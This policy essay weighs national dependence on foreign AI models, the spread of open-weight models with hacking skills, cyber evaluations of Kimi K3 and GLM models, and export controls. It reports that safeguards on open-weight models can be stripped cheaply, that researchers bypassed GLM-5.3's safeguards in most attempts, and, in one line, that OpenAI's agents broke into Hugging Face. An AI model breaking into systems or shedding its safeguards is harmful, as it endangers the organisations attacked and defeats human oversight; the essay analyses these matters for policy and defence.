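Once a state depends on a foreign model, it has to worry about losing access to it. When the American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning and usually without a right to compensation. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that the order at first made no exception for allies, and that when Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, it went only to approved American institutions. The restrictions therefore applied to an ally's cyber defence agency as they did to any other foreign user.

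The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a wider scramble for other suppliers and compares it with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. It never cut off its European allies, but they still built their own system, Galileo. Russia and China also invested in their own systems, and the combined cost was tens of billions of dollars.

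The comparison with navigation satellites describes governments' motives well, but a satellite remains useful for many years, whereas a government that trained its own model would have to keep paying to replace it. Most allies would find it cheaper to negotiate better terms with the countries that already have leading models.

### Guarantees, joint tests and local copies

| Arrangement | What the user state can examine | What happens if the host state orders a shutdown? |
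|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | Answers from the public service | Access ends at once |
| Guaranteed access | The same | Access continues if the host state keeps its promise |
| Joint testing | Answers with the filters off, and perhaps more | Access ends, but officials know more about the reason |
| Local servers run by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | The developer probably has to switch them off |
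| Isolated copy run by the user state | The weights, if the licence allows | The copy can keep running, without updates |

**Guaranteed access** would commit the host state to give notice, exempt certain users or leave an older model running. It would have spared allied hospitals and security agencies some trouble in June. But it would give the user state no say over how the model behaved, and it could make a dangerous model harder to withdraw. If the United States discovered that a model was giving working instructions for making a pathogen, it should not have to wait 30 days before cutting off other countries. A sensible guarantee would let the host state act immediately on a serious danger, but require it to show allied governments the evidence and offer them a safer model in the meantime. Allies would still have to trust the host state's judgement about which dangers were serious.

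**Joint testing** would reduce the need for trust. Britain already does some with the United States. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, a week after Moonshot announced the model. To compare it with leading American models, they ran those models with their filters switched off, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. An ordinary foreign customer could not have done that. An ally with such access can find a danger before its own citizens do and judge for itself whether an order like the one in June is justified. But it can't make the developer fix anything, and its access depends on good relations with both the developer and the developer's government.

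**Local hosting** can still leave control abroad. A developer might rent servers in Paris but control them from California, and an American order to the company could then shut them down as quickly as servers in the United States. Song and colleagues warn that technology firms sell "sovereignty as a service", with local clouds and legal packaging that look independent but make the customer more dependent. A government can check for this dependence by asking whether the service would still run if its foreign supplier disconnected. Software that needed a daily licence check from abroad, for example, would stop working.

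If a foreign government ran an isolated copy of a model, the developer could not reach it, as with the Pentagon's version of Claude. The government could keep its own logs, add its own filters and go on using the model after an order to cut off access. Google already sells its Gemini models on servers that customers can keep disconnected from the internet. If the licence also let officials inspect and fine-tune the weights, they could run most of the tests available to the host state's auditors, though they would still lack the training record.

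The host state would have to agree, since its export law is best suited to controlling transfers such as sending weights abroad. It would probably ask for something in return. Song and colleagues describe an American deal that gave the United Arab Emirates access to advanced computing power in exchange for accepting export controls and limits on working with China. A user state might therefore gain control over its copy of a model by giving up some freedom to choose its other partners.

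A state cannot always make local hosting compulsory. The USMCA forbids its members to require companies to put their servers in the country as a condition of doing business there. Under that rule, Mexico could buy a locally hosted model for its own ministries, but it could not require OpenAI to serve all Mexicans from Mexican data centres.

The main danger of isolated copies is theft, which becomes more likely with every copy. If the developer again has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year, and each of 20 governments has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99²⁰), or about 22%. That is more than four times the risk from the developer's copy alone, even though each government would have made its own supply more secure.

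## Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model gives away copies of its weights, which security teams try to prevent with closed models. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so for most governments they are also foreign models. But the measures that changed DeepSeek's app and Grok have little effect on a file that people have already downloaded. Clark observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a government can act through a small number of companies.

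### Why publication is permanent

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have taken the weights off its website when the Commerce Secretary's letter arrived on Friday evening. But everyone who had downloaded them since Tuesday could have kept using and sharing them, and the government would have had no list of who those people were.

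The developer also cannot see how people use the copies. If the espionage group of 2025 had run a downloaded model on its own servers, no developer would have seen its activity.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, or weaken them by accident. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users unintentionally damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the damage.

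A developer can forbid harmful uses in its licence, but it can't easily enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Chinese military researchers who allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

South Korea's experience with DeepSeek shows how little an agreement with a developer may cover. The country's data regulator persuaded DeepSeek to change how its app handled personal data. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. They used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to press reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee. The regulator's agreement was about privacy, and even a stricter agreement about hacking would not have bound anyone running a downloaded copy of the model.

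### Inspection without control

Open weights make a state auditor's work much easier. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing centre CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on servers it controlled. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not recognise the testers and give them a better-behaved version. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly.

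GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI wrote, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI treated these results as a minimum, because it tested the model with its refusals in place and a user with the weights could remove them. It published the assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the model. American officials could use the findings to warn hospitals or choose software for their own departments, but they could not order repairs to copies already in use.

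### The tests of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, were quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, the institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, and the weights came out on 27 July. The institutes used two hacking tests.

The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. A model receives a flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's computer.

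The second, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
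| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 was clearly behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack.

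A 10% success rate is more worrying than it looks, because an attacker can run a downloaded model repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had a deliberate route through it and no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

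The institutes switched off the American models' filters, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the table suggests. K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards, so the table more accurately reflects the help its users would get.

The assessment gave defenders four days' notice. It gave neither government a way to stop Moonshot from publishing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

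AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. In July it tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer network attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

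AISI's latest estimate is that the gap has broadly held. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

Other measurements give similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on tests of GLM-5.3. On general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, while CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

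Even if open-weight models stay the same length of time behind closed models, they will become more dangerous because closed models keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with no deliberate route through it. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke in on every completed run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest network. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will do so in 2027.

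### How much time a restriction buys

If the US government had permanently kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market from their release on 9 June 2026, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared around 9 October with a four-month lag, or around 9 February 2027 with an eight-month lag. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so a permanent ban would have delayed access to this level of capability on AISI's three networks until roughly November.

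Five months can be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic at first gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to trusted organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities. But finding vulnerabilities only protects people once someone repairs them, and repairs were already lagging far behind.

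Distillation complicates the calculation because a rival must be able to query a model to train on its answers. Suppose rivals can match a new closed model after eight months of their own research or four months after gaining access to it, whichever comes sooner.

| Time the closed model stays off the market | When its open-weight equivalent appears |
|---|---|
| None | After 4 months |
| 2 months | After 6 months |
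| 4 months or more | After 8 months |

In this example, a two-month restriction delays the open-weight model by two months, but no restriction can delay it by more than four months. If the rivals did not use distillation, their model would arrive after eight months whatever the government did. If someone stole the weights, the wait could end immediately.

American developers say distillation is widespread. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's answers to build a copy without its safeguards, and Google and Anthropic have published similar conclusions. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. The three American companies have a commercial interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success, but they describe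 much the same behaviour. None of these accounts establishes how many months distillation saves.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic responded in October with technical defences, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In Congress, the House bill *H.R. 8283* (2026) targets foreign adversaries who extract the features of closed American models. A draft described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would have officials identify the organisations responsible and consider sanctions. Such measures might lengthen the lag, but they can't remove abilities from a model that is already public.

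### Where a state can still intervene

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A state's best opportunity to intervene is before publication, while the developer has the only copies.

**Review before release** lets the developer's own government test the model and forbid its publication. The test should include a version with the refusals removed, because some users will remove them. Z.ai gave a partial example when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

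The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A government review with the power to block a release could have demanded more than a two-week delay. China is the state best placed to do this for the leading open-weight models, though its compulsory test for models does not require questions about hacking. The White House's voluntary review has so far left out open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

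**Hosting sites** are convenient places to intervene because most people look there first. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Removing a model would make it harder for casual users to find, but others could get it from a foreign site or a friend. The site would also have to look for altered copies under different names.

Cloud providers matter most for very large models. Few people own a server that can run Kimi K3, so a government could require rental companies to check customers' identities and refuse to host certain models. The companies would need a way to recognise a model that a customer had renamed or encrypted. Such rules would not cover smaller models that people can run without renting a server. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, and compressed versions of still smaller models run on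 home computers.

**Chip controls** can limit how many copies of a model someone runs and slow the training of the next one. In July, Senator Jim Banks added limits on exporting advanced chips to the Senate's 2027 defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). But smugglers get round such limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for over 600 eight-chip servers. Chinese users can also turn to Chinese-made chips. According to Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026), Alibaba and Huawei had both made their own chips work with K3 by the time its weights came out.

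Public purchasing rules bind the government itself. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary of a law already in force, covers AI from DeepSeek and its associated company High Flyer. Such a rule can keep an untrusted model away from official data, but it doesn't apply to criminals who run the model on their own computers.

Liability gives businesses a reason to be careful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that under the EU's revised product liability law, a company that sells a service built on an altered model can be liable for the harm it causes. The paper also identifies a gap in the EU's AI rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing the model's refusals takes too little computing to qualify. Lawmakers could close the gap by judging a change by its effect on behaviour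 instead of the amount of computing it requires. Even then, liability would do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that restrictions could also drive use underground. It cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This was mostly a data-policy problem for employers, so the survey is weak evidence about criminals, who would hide their use in any case. But it does suggest that banning a useful model would lead many ordinary users to break the rules, making the criminals among them harder to identify.

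### The American debate over Chinese models

Kimi K3's release prompted debate in Washington about a ban. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that in late July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit models like K3, and that Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed them. American companies had practical reasons to object. The House Homeland Security Committee, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor, found that businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

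The committee's report of November 2026, written jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues against relying on these models. It compares them with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The report argues that models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. It also warns that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests miss.

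The argument for banning Chinese open-weight models is mainly about protecting the businesses that use them. A ban could keep a model with a hidden fault out of a power company, if the company obeyed it. It would do much less to prevent misuse, since someone planning to attack the power company would ignore it. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about a different danger, the publication of models with hacking skills close to those of the best available. That danger would be the same if the developer were American.

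By mid-October there was still no general ban. Zhou describes a combination of purchasing restrictions, defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) records a bill, introduced in August, to promote the use of American open models. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts what Americans may send to a company, so it didn't stop them from downloading Z.ai's models.

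Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill addresses derivative models, which are built from other models. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

Any rule on derivatives has to define how closely a model must be related to the original to be covered. An insurer that fine-tunes K3 to sort claims has clearly made a derivative. Singapore's SEA-LION series includes further-trained versions of Alibaba's models, so a strict rule could stop American government departments from using an ally's public model. A model trained on K3's answers contains none of K3's weights but may have acquired some of its behavior. If the rule also covered these distilled models, developers would have to trace the source of every training example.

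Enforcement would depend heavily on honest records. Since any further training changes a model's fingerprint, an inspector would have to compare its weights or answers statistically with those of the original. That might expose a lightly altered copy, but a supplier that wanted to hide a model's origin could keep training it.

### China's draft export controls

China, where most of these models originate, has also proposed controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. The American order in June did almost the reverse by cutting off foreigners'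 remote use.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. This is sensible, since Beijing could not recall K3's weights. Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, so officials could still stop a dangerous model before publication. The ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

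ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the draft has not ended open releases. Whether the licences will make foreigners safer depends on what officials check. They could hold back a model because it helps with cyberattacks, or because they want foreign companies to pay for it.

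### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions. These were commonly limited to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

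Strong encryption spread despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. PGP's supporters also printed the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government abandoned most of the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weakened export versions.

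Border checks cannot stop published weights, just as they could not stop the encryption program PGP. But a capable programmer could write an encryption program at home from published mathematics, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling the next model than they had of controlling the next encryption program. China and the United States would have to act together, because otherwise developers in one country could publish models that developers in the other had to withhold.

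The controls on encryption also did harm, because encryption mostly protects people and weakening it left ordinary customers exposed while criminals used PGP. The same objection applies to blocking a model that defenders need, but only weakly to withholding one that explains how to make a pathogen.

### What defenders and dependent states gain

Open-weight models can be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both seem right about different defenders. A software company with good engineers can start using a new model about as fast as an attacker can, but an understaffed hospital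 will be slower whichever models are public.

Defenders can also run an open-weight model privately, without sending confidential code to a supplier, and AISI points out that no provider can change or withdraw it. Open-weight models can cost less, too. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that last price, small charities could afford to test their own networks, but criminals could also afford to search other people's for weaknesses.

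For countries without a leading developer, open weights may be the only way to have a capable model of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and just 30 of those offer the kind of chips AI needs. A government running an open-weight model in June 2026 would have kept access to it throughout the American order. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open weights as a hedge for this reason, but considers them politically vulnerable. Beijing could stop the release of new models, or Washington could press its allies not to use them. Copies already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind.

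These benefits don't require every model to be open. Most of the private hosting, research and adaptation that AISI describes could continue with models that give attackers little new help. The hardest decisions concern the few most capable models, because the same skills that make them useful to defenders also make them dangerous.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

A reliable safeguard inside the weights would make those decisions much easier, but nobody has one yet. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the British institute found in 2025 that people could undo existing protections against tampering within minutes.

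A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that removing its refusals reveals nothing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights trained on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use the dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. They were also far smaller than K3.

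Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and removing all of it would leave the model of little use for writing software.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowered it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three simulated networks. This may be because the reduction affected only exploit writing, while breaking into a network also takes planning and the use of stolen passwords. AISI could test how durable the reduction is by fine-tuning a copy of the model and measuring how much of the lost skill returns, and at what cost. If a few thousand dollars of computing restored it, Moonshot's precaution would stop casual users but not a criminal gang.
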